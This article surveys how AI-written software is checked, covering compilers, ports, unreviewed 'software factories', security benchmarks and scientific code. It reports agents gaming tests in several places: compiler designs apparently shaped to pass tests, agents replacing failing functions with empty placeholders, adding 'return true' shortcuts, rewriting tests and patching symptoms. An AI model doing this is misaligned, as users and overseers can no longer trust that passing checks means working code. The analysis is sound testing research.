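- On x86 processors, the kind in most PCs, Linux starts in an old 16-bit mode. The new compiler could produce correct code for this stage, but the result took up over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows 32. It therefore called GCC for that part, which Carlini describes as cheating.

A slow or oversized program can still give the right answers, so tests that check only its answers won't reject it. Speed is easy enough to measure, although agents can exploit gaps in performance tests too, as the section on databases and GPU code describes. Carlini made one agent responsible for efficient output, so the slow code can't be blamed entirely on a missing test.

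New features and bug fixes often broke existing features. Carlini tried hard to remove several of the compiler's limitations but didn't fully succeed, and the compiler had nearly reached the limit of what Opus 4.6 could do. People knew about these faults, but the agents couldn't repair them without causing others.

Lattner read the compiler's code and history and found faults that the tests could not reveal. He judged it a competent textbook implementation, of the sort a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project, but several design choices seemed intended to pass tests. The examples in *The Claude C Compiler* include a parser (the part that reads the source code) with poor error recovery, and an optimizer that re-read finished assembly text when it should have worked on a structured form of the program.

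Lattner worried most about how the compiler handled system headers, the files that tell a C program which functions the operating system provides. Real headers are messy and hard to read correctly. Apparently, the compiler did not parse them and instead had what its tests needed written directly into its code. Lattner concluded that the compiler wouldn't generalise well beyond its test suite, and thought its list of reported bugs confirmed this.

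### Testing the compiler on new programs

John Regehr ran an experiment that bears on Lattner's conclusion. His research group developed Csmith and YARPGen, two of the best-known tools for testing compilers with random programs. Csmith's C programs are checked by comparing the results from two compilers, whereas YARPGen can predict what its own programs should print. By the time Regehr (2026) became interested in the new compiler, a report on its GitHub page showed that it had miscompiled 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen.

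Regehr ran YARPGen until it found a miscompilation, shrank the test program to a few lines with another tool, and asked Codex to fix the bug. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 more YARPGen programs produced no miscompilation, and neither did about 200,000 from Csmith.

Many of the bugs involved confusion over the size of a number or whether it could be negative. For example, the same 32 bits can represent 3,357,492,005 or −937,475,291, depending on how the program declares the number. One of Regehr's shrunken programs did little more than divide the larger number by three and print the result, and the compiler got it wrong. Regehr attributed such bugs to implementing C without reading the standard closely, and didn't recall finding any like them in GCC.

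This is some evidence against a strong version of Lattner's claim. As Regehr noted, the design could easily have been so specialised to the original tests that no short list of repairs would have helped. But random testing misses much of what Lattner criticised. Csmith and YARPGen generate valid programs, so they don't test how the compiler handles a programmer's mistakes, and the programs rely little on system headers.

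The same caution applies to the 200,000 clean runs. If the programs are independent samples, no failures in 200,000 means the failure rate is probably below one in 67,000, but only for the kind of programs the tool generates. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) recall that after Csmith had apparently stopped finding bugs in GCC and LLVM, other techniques found large numbers of them. Csmith's own biases had limited what it could find. Only a formal proof about the compiled code could cover every program, and the section on machine-checked proofs describes what that takes.

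Regehr also had to use some judgment. One shrunken program contained *undefined behaviour*, an operation for which the C standard allows any result. There was nothing to fix, but Codex tried anyway and went badly wrong. Regehr noticed and discarded the change. Apart from that, Regehr did not try to understand the fixes and did not know whether they were good beyond seeming to work.

People disagree about how impressive the compiler is, partly because the model was trained on existing compilers. The agents had no internet access, but Lattner thinks Claude effectively translated large parts of LLVM and GCC into Rust, though he still calls the project a milestone. Regehr thinks many programmers couldn't write a compiler this capable in six months, but he also says that to people who work on production compilers it isn't even a useful prototype. The training data matters a great deal when using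 this result to predict how agents would do on other kinds of software, because few programs have so many public predecessors.

### Ports checked by identical output

A *port* is a version of an existing program for another language or type of machine. The original program provides a reference answer for any input, so ports are well suited to differential testing.

Andreas Kling, who founded the Ladybird web browser, used Claude Code and Codex to move part of its JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. That part compiles JavaScript into *bytecode*, simple instructions that the rest of the engine runs. In *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, Kling (2026) reports that the 25,000-line port took about two weeks and would have taken months by hand.

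Kling required the new bytecode to match the old byte for byte. This is a stricter standard than Carlini could apply, and it worked only because the Rust code was designed to copy the old version's internal choices. Kling compared the two versions on 52,898 tests from test262, JavaScript's conformance suite, and on 12,461 of Ladybird's own tests. No test had a worse result than before. Kling also browsed the web with both versions running side by side to check that they agreed on the JavaScript on real websites. According to Ladybird (2026), the Rust version was the default on all platforms by the end of the month, with a setting to run the comparison.

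A port that produces identical output also keeps the old program's bugs, which is usually acceptable and often the goal. The Rust code still reads like translated C++, and Kling plans to simplify it once the project is ready to retire the old version. After that, Ladybird will no longer have the old version to compare against and will have to rely on its tests and reviewers when someone changes the code.

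Kling directed the work closely through hundreds of small prompts and had different models look for mistakes in the result. Agents had more freedom in the much larger port of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript outside a browser. Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used an early version of Claude Fable 5 to move it from the language Zig to Rust, mainly to prevent memory errors, as the Bun team (2026) explains. Up to 64 agents at a time ported 535,496 lines in 11 days for about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

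The Bun team already had a test suite written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript. Willison (2026) observed that it could therefore serve as a conformance suite for the new version, whatever language that version was in. On Linux, the suite contained 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million individual checks. At least two other agents also reviewed each change, with the sole job of finding reasons why it wouldn't work.

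Even so, the agents initially took shortcuts. When Sumner asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders. Sumner then told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. Before merging the port, Sumner confirmed that the tests were actually running and that every test passed on every platform.

The Bun team later found and fixed 19 regressions. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, Zig's `assert` always runs the code inside its brackets, while Rust's `debug_assert!` runs it only in the debugging version, which is not the one users install. One `debug_assert!` contained a step that Bun needed for updating web pages during development, so the feature worked in debugging but broke for some users.

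In another case, an agent left a placeholder value of 64 where the old program used 2,048. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects exceeded the lower limit. Running both versions on a large enough project would have exposed the mistake.

Nineteen regressions is not many for a port of this size, and the new version also fixes 128 old bugs. Prisma, a company outside Anthropic, put a preview of the port into production for one of its services because it passed Prisma's tests, which the older build had failed.

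### Rebuilding programs without the source code

The agents that ported Ladybird and Bun could read the old code. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research organisation Epoch AI developed with METR, an agent gets a program's documentation, some test inputs and a copy of the program that it can run but not read. It must write a new program whose text output exactly matches the original's. About a third of the tests are hidden, so an agent can't pass by storing a table of answers. Epoch AI counts a task as solved only if every test passes.

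Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that the same work would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests and failed on a rarely used command for date annotations, so Epoch AI calls the result near-perfect but not strictly a full solution.

The developers announced the benchmark in April, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) presented a fuller version in June, when Opus 4.7 led with 56%. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* notes that every model failed the most complex tasks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes the developers' estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and rebuilt only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. Some of the success may come from memory, since most of the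 original programs are open source. But agents rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorized, and failed on some they seemed to remember.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that these newer models helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* reports that the models have also built an operating system from scratch.

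MirrorCode's 25 programs all run from a command line and produce text that a script can compare character by character. Most business applications have graphical interfaces, many kinds of users and changing requirements, and often there is no finished original to copy.

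## Business applications shipped without human code review

Developers can check a new C compiler against GCC, but they have no such reference for what one company's invoicing system should show a customer. Even so, some teams have stopped reading the code their agents write.

The best-known example is StrongDM, which sells software that controls who can use which systems at work. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, the company's co-founder and chief technology officer, McCarthy (2026), set out two rules for a three-person team: humans must not write code, and they must not review it.

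### StrongDM's software factory

McCarthy calls the arrangement a *software factory*. People supply specifications and descriptions of how customers will use the product. Agents then write code, run the checks and revise the code until it passes.

The team began in July 2025 and didn't get far until it added tests. The agents then found shortcuts, such as the line `return true`. If a function should report whether a customer has paid an invoice, and all the tests use paid invoices, that line passes every test. Agents could also rewrite tests stored alongside the code.

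The team therefore moved to *scenarios*, which describe how someone uses the software from beginning to end. For example, a new employee might join the sales team, receive access to its shared folder, move to finance a month later and lose that access. The team often keeps the scenarios outside the codebase, where the agents can't read or edit them, and a language model judges the outcome.

Scenarios are like hidden tests in that the agents can't see them, but the results determine whether the agents keep working. According to StrongDM's *The Principles*, the loop runs until the hidden scenarios pass and stay passing. After enough attempts, a faulty program may pass by luck, so passing a scenario the agents have already failed several times is weaker evidence that the program works than passing a new one.

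The team also replaced the usual pass or fail with a score called *satisfaction*, the fraction of all runs through all scenarios that would probably satisfy the user. If the factory runs 40 scenarios 25 times each and the judge approves 960 of the 1,000 runs, satisfaction is 96%. A fraction suits software that contains a language model and so behaves a little differently each time. But it gives every failure the same weight. Satisfaction would be 96% whether all 40 failed runs were slow replies or one of them left a dismissed employee with access to the payroll.

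StrongDM's product works with other companies' services. Running thousands of trials an hour against the real services would exceed their usage limits and cost money, so the agents built working imitations of six of them, including Okta, which manages employees' logins, and Slack, a messaging service. The imitations, which McCarthy calls the Digital Twin Universe, also let the team simulate failures that would be dangerous to cause in a live service.

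The programmer Simon Willison (2026), one of the few outsiders to see the factory at work, described it in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*. The imitations impressed him most. As he understood it, the team gave agents a service's public documentation and had them build a program that behaved the same way. Jay Taylor, who created the imitations, added that the agents aimed for full compatibility with the popular software libraries that programs use to connect to the real service. Those libraries act as a partial oracle, because a library written for the real Okta should also work with the copy.

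The copy can still differ from the real service in ways that the documentation and libraries don't reveal. If the real service takes a minute to withdraw a permission and the copy does it instantly, a scenario about removing a dismissed employee's access will pass in the factory but fail for a customer.

### Praise, doubts and later developments

Willison compared the hidden scenarios to an outside team of testers, which is an expensive but very effective way to find faults. He was surprised to see the method used for security software, which seemed like the least suitable place for unreviewed code. McCarthy suggests that a factory has room for improvement if it spends less than $1,000 per engineer per day on AI models, or about $20,000 a month. Willison found the method far less interesting at that price.

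Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that the same class of technology writes the code and checks whether it works. Testing is useful largely because a human tester makes different assumptions from the programmer. The article also asks who would be liable if an error that no human had seen caused an access system to fail. StrongDM could honestly tell customers who asked how it built the product, but no industry standard defines a sufficient satisfaction score.

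StrongDM's team mixes models from different companies. The 13 February entry in its *Weather Report* (2026), a series of updates on the models it uses, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex as the default for writing code, with critiques from Anthropic's Opus. Using both should catch some mistakes that only one model makes. It won't help much when the specification omits a requirement, because neither model is given it.

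The security company Delinea has since bought StrongDM, as Ordman (2026) announced on 5 March in *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization*. In May, a follow-up from the factory's team, *How to Build Your Own Software Factory* (2026), advised readers to check results without relying on the agent's claims, and to let events trigger the work automatically only after the basic loop runs successfully.

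McCarthy's article gives no satisfaction scores, no count of faults customers found and no comparison with reviewed code. It shows that three people can run such a workflow, but not that the workflow produces safer software than ordinary review.

### Rules that nobody wrote down

StrongDM recommends leaving agents to work from start to finish "when intent is complete", meaning that specifications, tests or an existing program already define what the software should do. Business applications rarely meet this condition, although the C compiler did, thanks to a published standard and decades of tests.

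In *No Room for Bugs* (2026), the computer scientist Joe Hellerstein distinguishes rules that every program should follow from rules specific to one program. Every program should avoid corrupting its own memory, and the compiler for a language such as Rust can reject most programs that would. The rule that each voter votes once is specific to voting systems. A compiler can't enforce such a rule unless someone has stated it in a form the compiler can check.

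A passage quoted in Willison's *63 posts tagged “software-engineering”* (2026) describes a software project's real language as the shared understanding of what its concepts mean, which rules matter and who owns what. Little of this understanding is in one document. Some is in the code, and some exists only in conversations and arguments.

Invoices show what can go wrong. Suppose a wholesaler asks an agent for a web page where customers can look up their invoices by number. The agent writes this:

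```
def show_invoice(user, number):
    if not user.logged_in:
        return "Please log in"
    invoice = find_invoice(number)
    if invoice is None:
        return "Not found"
    return invoice
```

It also writes three tests:

| Test | Expected result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A visitor who hasn't logged in asks for invoice 1041 | Request to log in | Pass |
| A bakery asks for its own invoice, 1041 | The invoice | Pass |
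| The bakery asks for invoice 9999, which doesn't exist | "Not found" | Pass |

Together the tests run every line of the function, but they don't detect that a florist with an account can also request invoice 1041 and see what the bakery pays for flour. The wholesaler never said that customers may see only their own invoices, because it seemed too obvious to mention.

This version of the mistake is well known, and a good agent would probably avoid it. It could add a line that checks whether the invoice belongs to the user's company, and a fourth test in which the florist asks for the bakery's invoice and gets nothing.

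A few months after release, the bakery's bookkeeper asks for access. An agent changes the function so that users with the role "bookkeeper" can open invoices, and adds a test in which the bookkeeper opens invoice 1041. All five tests pass, including the one with the florist, who isn't a bookkeeper. But every bookkeeper in the system can now read every customer's invoices. The wholesaler would have wanted bookkeepers to see only the invoices of clients who appointed them, and presumably only until the appointment ends. The original specification, however careful, didn't include that rule because nobody had needed it yet.

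Hidden scenarios would expose the fault only if their author thought to include a bookkeeper and a customer who had not appointed that bookkeeper. A satisfaction score could even make the software look better than it is, because the bookkeeper is satisfied to have received the invoice, and the other customers are satisfied because they don't know that a stranger can read their invoices.

Agents may make this worse, according to the passage Willison quotes. Programmers who wanted to change someone else's part of a system used to have to read the code and ask its owner questions, which was slow but passed on some of the shared understanding. A colleague who reviewed the bookkeeper change might have asked, "Which bookkeepers?" Writing a formal specification would also require someone to answer that question, as the section on machine-checked proofs describes, but the answer would still have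 to come from the wholesaler.

### Can AI find violations of unwritten rules?

The bookkeeper fault is a *logic bug*, which means the program breaks a rule about how it should behave but doesn't crash or report an error. Automatic tools mostly look for crashes and similar failures, so they tend to miss such bugs. In December 2026, Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* compared four ways of using language models to find logic bugs. Carlini, who ran the compiler project, co-wrote the paper.

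The methods were:

- **Agentic code review:** an agent reads the code, forms a guess about what might be wrong and tries it out.
- **Informal correctness proofs:** the model argues in ordinary language that the code always obeys a rule. A step it can't justify may point to a bug.
- **Fuzzing:** a program runs the code on a huge number of generated inputs, while checks written with the model's help look for violations.
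- **Symbolic execution:** a tool treats the inputs as unknowns, as in algebra, and works out which values would lead to each part of the program. Here the model directed the tool.

*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test using 21 bugs that developers had already repaired in the database SQLite, the compression tools zstd and Brotli, and the image library image-png. The model received the unrepaired code and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. The researchers counted a bug as found if an input produced different results in the unrepaired and repaired versions. They ran each method three times per bug, in separate sets of trials with and without the broken rule supplied.

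Claude Mythos 5 found this many of the 21 bugs:

| Method | Model had to infer the rule | Researchers supplied the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

The count of 13 bugs for symbolic execution overstates how well the method worked, because the model found those bugs while reading the code, and the symbolic tool itself confirmed only two. The two simplest methods therefore did best, and both depend on the model inferring what the code is for.

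The difference between the columns matters more for business software. The same model missed one bug in code review when it was given the rule and ten when it wasn't. Much of the difficulty was knowing what the program should do, so a company could make AI review far more effective by writing down its rules.

Newer models are better at inferring the rules. When Anthropic's researchers tried code review without supplying the rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Antipov (2026), in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*, notes that the sample of 21 is small and that the newer models have memorized some of the old bugs, which may explain part of the improvement.

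Memorization can't explain finding bugs that nobody had reported. The proof method found more than a hundred violations in the part of Linux that decides whether small add-on programs are safe to run, including one present since 2020. The researchers also found dozens of violations of the Rust compiler's safety rules. In older versions of the projects they studied, the models found 316 bugs beyond the original 21. Developers had already known about or fixed 189 of those 316.

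These results look much better than the unreliable verdicts that Cuadron and Gupta measured, but the task was different. Anthropic's model could submit many guesses, and the researchers could check them against the repaired program. A company reviewing a new feature has no repaired version, so someone must decide whether each reported problem is real.

Business rules may also be harder to infer. An image library has a public file format, and its code contains many clues to what the output should be. The wholesaler's code doesn't show whether a bookkeeper should lose access on the day a client leaves or at the end of the tax year.

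Companies are adopting AI review anyway, to keep up with the code their agents write. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) describes a set of Anthropic agents, launched in November, that review pull requests on GitHub. AI reviewers will probably find many bugs that a tired colleague would miss. They would do better with a list of the company's rules.

### Code that works but isn't secure

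Much of the damage from unwritten rules is to security, since customers rarely ask for it explicitly. Some benchmarks therefore score each program separately on whether it works and whether it is secure.

BaxBench, which Vero and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests how well models write the server side of small web applications. The best model at the time produced working code for 62% of the tasks. On average, the benchmark's tests found security holes in about half of each model's working programs.

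Late that year, SusVibes, by Zhao and colleagues, tested agents on 200 feature requests from real open-source projects. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4 produced working code for 61% of them, but the code was also secure for only 10.5%, so about five out of six working solutions were insecure. Zhao and colleagues deliberately chose features that human programmers had originally built with a security flaw. The 10.5% is therefore not an estimate for ordinary features, and it doesn't show that agents are less careful than people. Both results also come from models that are now well behind the best.

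A more recent experiment tested repairs instead of new features. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password manager company 1Password had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six serious and complicated security flaws in real software. In the study, which began in May 2026, they varied the instructions, the accuracy of the information they gave the models, and whether the model could revise its work after automatic checks. A repair counted as successful only if it closed every known route to the flaw without wrongly changing anything else.

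Both models had a low success rate. They often closed some routes and left others open, or added code that passed the tests without removing the cause. In the wholesaler's case, a model might fix the invoice page so that a test of the page passes, but leave the same invoices available through the "Download PDF" button.

A test of six hard flaws can't show how often agents get routine security work wrong, and the standard for success was strict. The kind of failure is still informative because it occurred with much newer models than the two benchmarks used, and even when the models could check their work. Mierczuk and colleagues recommend oversight by engineers who know the codebase.

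### Watching the software and rolling it back

Supporters of fast release reasonably argue that a business application doesn't need to be perfect when it goes live if its owners can notice and undo faults quickly. Teams use *monitoring*, which raises an alarm when errors increase, and *feature flags*, which switch a new feature on for only some users. They can also *roll back* to the previous version. Suppose a change breaks the payment button, but only 1% of a shop's 20,000 customers have the new version. At most 200 people are affected, the errors set off an alarm, and someone switches the feature off within minutes. Having people read every change to prevent such a fault might cost the shop more than the fault itself.

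*Escaping the No-Code Platform by Building a Software Factory* (Cate, 2026) provides some evidence from Twill, a marketplace where people earn money if a company hires someone they recommended. Cate, the engineer who rebuilt Twill's software, reports that a two-person team merged 31 changes in April 2026 and 931 in November. Urgent repairs to the live product, or *hotfixes*, fell from eight in August, when the new platform launched, to four in November.

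*What validation looks like in a two-person software factory* (Cate, 2026) lists the checks behind those numbers. Every change is tested against roughly 1,700 test files, and running the automatic checks costs more than the AI does. Before an agent's repair is accepted, the agent must undo it, show that a named test now fails, and then restore it. This catches tests that run faulty code and still pass.

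The project also has dozens of rules of its own, each added after a bug or a near miss. One, for example, requires every email to go through the same piece of code. This is a sensible way to turn unwritten rules into written ones, but it works only after something has gone wrong or nearly gone wrong. Seven of August's eight hotfixes repaired defects that were discovered once real users arrived. In November, only one of the four hotfixes did, and the other three were urgent changes to what the business wanted.

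Twill also keeps people in the process. An owner must approve changes to the database. Before a release, a person accepts any differences in how the pages look and checks how many records a database change will affect. Afterwards, a person logs in and clicks through the live product. The team now focuses on the steps where a mistake would be serious or visible instead of on ordinary code.

The count of hotfixes includes only faults that somebody noticed. A broken payment button causes errors and complaints, but the bookkeeper fault causes neither, because the server is successfully delivering an invoice to someone who asked for it. The fault could last for months without affecting statistics like Twill's. To catch it, a company has to monitor something more specific, such as how often users open records of customers they have no connection with, and that again requires someone to know the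 rule.

Rolling back a release restores the old code but doesn't undo what the new code has already done. If a new version adds the wrong tax to 3,000 invoices and emails them overnight, restoring the old version won't recall them. For this reason, Twill first tests database changes on a restored copy of its live data. Mistakes are even harder to correct in some kinds of software, such as the lending contract described in a later section.

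Even reversible faults can be expensive. On 5 March 2026, Amazon's shopping site and app failed for several hours, which the company blamed on a faulty software deployment. The Financial Times then reported that an internal Amazon briefing had described a series of incidents and listed AI-assisted changes among the contributing factors. According to the newspaper, junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

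Amazon disputed the connection with AI, saying that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. If so, the outages are poor evidence that agents write unreliable software. They are better evidence that companies may not be able to reverse a bad change quickly, since Amazon has far more experience of monitoring and reversing changes than most companies that might ship unread code, and its customers still couldn't shop for hours.

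## Scientific software, where the right answer is unknown

With scientific software, there is often nobody who can say what the right output is, because researchers write simulations to find out things that nobody knows yet. The wholesaler, by contrast, could have said which bookkeepers should see which invoices if anyone had asked. A chemist might simulate how strongly a new drug binds to a protein because making the drug and measuring it would take months. If the program gives −38 kilojoules per mole, the chemist can't look up whether it should have been −42.

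Software engineers call this the *oracle problem*. In *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982), the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called a program non-testable if no oracle exists to check its output, or if working out the right output would take an impractical amount of effort. Examples include programs written to find an unknown answer and programs that produce more output than anyone can check. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveys ways to automate oracles. When none is good enough, a person has to judge the output.

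That is a poor fit for coding agents, which may revise their code many times an hour. The chemist can't inspect every version, and might not recognise a wrong binding energy anyway.

### Checks that don't need the right answer

Weyuker also pointed out that testers can often tell that a result is wrong without knowing the right one. DevelopSense, a site about software testing, gives the example of a cosine. It always lies between −1 and 1, so a program that reports the cosine of 72 as 4.2 has a fault.

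Such a check can reveal an error without showing where it is. *AInsteinBench* (Duston, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 244 tasks from six widely used scientific projects. One task involved PySCF, a quantum chemistry program, whose calculation for diamond never converged. An energy that has to be negative in a material like diamond could come out positive. The cause was one wrong sign in the code that handles the crystal's symmetry. The agent concluded that some energies were in the wrong order and added code to sort them, but it did not correct the sign.

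*Metamorphic testing*, an idea from 1998, checks how a program's output changes when its input changes. For example, rotating a molecule in empty space can't change its energy. A tester can calculate the energy, rotate the molecule and calculate again. If the results differ by more than rounding error, the program is wrong, even though nobody knows the true energy.

Suppose a molecule has just two atoms with opposite charges, and the first atom is at the origin. In suitable units, the electrical energy is −1 divided by the distance between the atoms. Program A measures that distance incorrectly, adding the lengths along each axis instead of using the straight-line distance. Program B divides by the square of the distance, which would be right for the strength of the force but not for the energy.

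| Position of the second atom | Correct program | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 0) | −0.200 | −0.143 | −0.040 |
| Rotated by 90°: (−4, 3, 0) | −0.200 | −0.143 | −0.040 |
| Rotated onto an axis: (5, 0, 0) | −0.200 | −0.200 | −0.040 |

The 90° rotation doesn't expose the error in program A, because the lengths along the axes are still 3 and 4. Rotating the molecule onto an axis does, so trying many angles helps. But no rotation will expose the error in program B, which gives the same wrong energy at every angle.

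A different test would catch program B. Doubling the distance should halve the energy, but program B divides it by four. A program that confused two units of length would still pass both tests, because all its energies would be wrong by the same factor. To catch that mistake, the tester needs at least one answer from another source, such as a laboratory measurement.

Agents can devise metamorphic tests themselves. In another task that Duston and colleagues describe, an agent had to correct the energies that OpenMM, a molecular simulation program, gave for systems with a net electric charge. OpenMM calculates electrical energy in two parts, and a setting called alpha controls how the energy is split between them. The setting is only a computational convenience, so it shouldn't affect the total. The agent put a single charged particle in a simulated box and found that changing alpha from 3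 to 4 changed the energy by about 1.3 kilojoules per mole.

The agent then derived the missing term from theory and added it, which reduced the difference to about 0.001. A finer grid reduced it to 0.00002, which suggests the remainder was ordinary numerical error. The project's tests had not checked for the missing term, so the agent improved on the tests it was given.

A failed task shows the limits of the method. An agent had to write code that sets up a simulation of two massive objects joined by a wormhole. The code adds up terms numbered from −N to N. The agent made the negative-numbered terms count as negative mass and left out the middle term, which equals 1 at every point in space. A comparison with stored results exposed the failure, and changing two lines fixed it.

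Without those stored results, a tester could have checked that values at mirrored points match, since this wormhole is symmetrical. That check would have revealed the negative masses but not the missing middle term, because subtracting the same amount everywhere leaves the picture symmetrical.

A simpler reason ordinary tests can miss scientific errors is that they check only one side of a rule. RDKit, a chemistry toolkit, computes three-dimensional shapes for molecules and should reject molecules that can't exist. It was also rejecting some real molecules with small, strained rings. The developers relaxed the limits only for those molecules, but an agent relaxed them for all molecules. The agent's version passed every test because the tests checked that RDKit now accepted the real molecules, but not that it still rejected impossible ones.

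The best agent in *AInsteinBench*, running Claude Opus 4.5, solved 44.0% of the tasks. Models have improved a lot since then, so a more recent benchmark is a better guide to how often agents get scientific code right.

### Visible and hidden tests in SWE-bench Science

*SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 119 tasks from 98 open-source projects in 20 fields, including chemistry, astronomy and civil engineering. In one task, a program transfers a map of numbered brain regions onto a model of the brain's surface. If a point falls between regions 3 and 7, the program has to pick one of them, because averaging the numbers would put the point in region 5, which could be in a different part of the brain.

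The agent could see the code, a description of the problem, the necessary scientific definitions and some tests. The hidden tests changed details such as the scale of the data, the order of the coordinates or the boundary conditions, so a repair that only handled the visible example would probably fail. The researchers could write these tests because they already had a correct repair for each task, which a scientist working on a new problem wouldn't have.

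These are the results for four of the eight agents:

| Model | Average score, visible tests | Average score, hidden tests | Tasks with every hidden test passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.64% | 75.11% | 47.90% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100.00% | 73.16% | 42.02% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.32% | 75.57% | 40.34% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 96.64% | 51.79% | 14.29% |

Opus 5's average score fell from 96.64% on visible tests to 75.11% on hidden ones, a drop of about 22 percentage points. It passed every hidden test on 47.90% of tasks, but this solve rate is not comparable to the average scores. An agent that failed one of twenty hidden tests on every task would have an average score of 95% and solve no tasks.

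The stricter count is still more useful for deciding whether to accept a change, because a single mishandled case can spoil a scientific result. The visible tests barely helped with that decision. Qwen3.5 scored the same as Opus 5 on the visible tests but solved less than a third as many tasks, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed every visible test but failed 58% of the tasks.

The tasks came in three types. In some, the agent had to repair a bug that users had reported. In others, it received a suspicious scientific result and had to find the cause. In the rest, it had to connect several parts of a program into a working whole.

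| Model | Reported bugs (52 tasks) | Suspicious results (49) | Connecting parts (18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 38% | 65% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 27% | 57% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35% | 47% | 39% |

All eight agents did better on the suspicious results than on the reported bugs, which is surprising because finding an unknown cause sounds harder. This is possibly because the researchers designed the suspicious results around a scientific scenario, while the reported bugs came from the messier history of real projects. The differences in the last column mean little, since Opus 5 solved only five of those tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only eight.

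### Why the agents failed

Xu and colleagues read the failed attempts and sorted them by cause:

| Cause of failure | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | All eight agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or incomplete scientific idea | 24 | 18 | 177 |
| Repaired the symptom, not the cause | 2 | 13 | 98 |
| Repaired one part but not others that depended on it | 21 | 21 | 211 |
| Handled the observed case but not related ones | 11 | 19 | 153 |
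| Total | 58 | 71 | 639 |

Opus 5 had four more failures in which the attempt or its evaluation didn't run properly. Sorting the failures took judgment, and some could presumably fit more than one row. Even so, the largest group, about a third of the failures, came from a problem familiar in any large program. These failures resembled those of the models that closed some routes to a security flaw and left others open. Only 28% of the failures came mainly from getting the science wrong.

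To test whether missing knowledge was the main obstacle, the researchers gave two models equations, excerpts from papers, expert advice and other background for 91 tasks. DeepSeek-V4-flash, the weaker model, solved 21 tasks with the background and 15 without it. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 29 with it and 33 without.

Neither difference is large enough to rule out chance. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, solved eight tasks only with the background and twelve only without it. Xu and colleagues suggest that background can help by ruling out bad repairs but can also lead an agent to focus on the wrong explanation. A scientist who gives an agent a plausible theory about a bug should probably also ask it to test the theory.

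### How much harder is scientific code?

Vaughan (2026), in *SWE-bench Science*, compares the best score of 47.90% with the more than 85% that leading agents achieve on SWE-bench Verified, and attributes the difference to the scientific understanding that the tasks require. That may explain part of the difference, but the comparison is weak. Xu and colleagues removed tasks whose repairs were too simple and designed the hidden tests to catch shallow repairs. SWE-bench Verified uses a different kind of test, and OpenAI found that models had been trained on some of its solutions.

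A fair comparison would give the same agents a matched set of ordinary programming tasks, selected as strictly as the scientific ones and graded by equally demanding hidden tests. Nobody has run that comparison with this benchmark, so its results can't show how much harder scientific code is.

Hidden tests can also reject good work. Duston and colleagues found a test that required a calculation to finish within nine rounds. An agent's repair took about 16 rounds but matched the correct energy to at least nine decimal places. The researchers treated this as a fault in the test, because the original bug report hadn't asked for speed.

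Vaughan found that Opus 5 was still first on the public leaderboard of 24 August 2026, at 47.90%, while GPT-5.6 Sol had risen to 46.22%. Stronger models have come out since, so the best score would probably be higher now. Opus 5 also led in most fields on a separate benchmark, Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, but Terminal-Bench reports that Claude Fable 5 led in the mathematical sciences, with only 33.3%.

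### Eight projects by working scientists

Benchmark tasks come with tests, but scientists who use agents in their own work have to find or build the oracle themselves. Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues, in *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, an OpenAI field report, collected eight such projects, mostly in biology:

| Project | Purpose | Checked against | Problems along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
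| MHCflurry | Predicts which protein fragments immune cells can see | The old version's predictions for 315 cases | Different default settings changed the numbers slightly |
| rustar-aligner | Matches RNA fragments to a genome | An older program, STAR | Some errors appeared only in a full workflow |
| RustQC | Checks the quality of RNA data | 15 older tools | Rare cases appeared only in large, real datasets |
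| HelixForge | Inserts known mutations into real DNA data | The requested mutations and an older program | Overlapping edits gave plausible but wrong genomes |
| hifiasm | Assembles genomes from fragments | The order of fragments in the original's output | Early ideas suited only the small test data |
| cyvcf2 | Reads files of genetic variants | Existing tests | Reviewers added several small checks |
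| bayesm | Fits statistical models | The original package's averages | Two extensions had serious errors |
| HI.SIM | Simulates DNA sequencing data | Byte-identical output | No wrong output reported |

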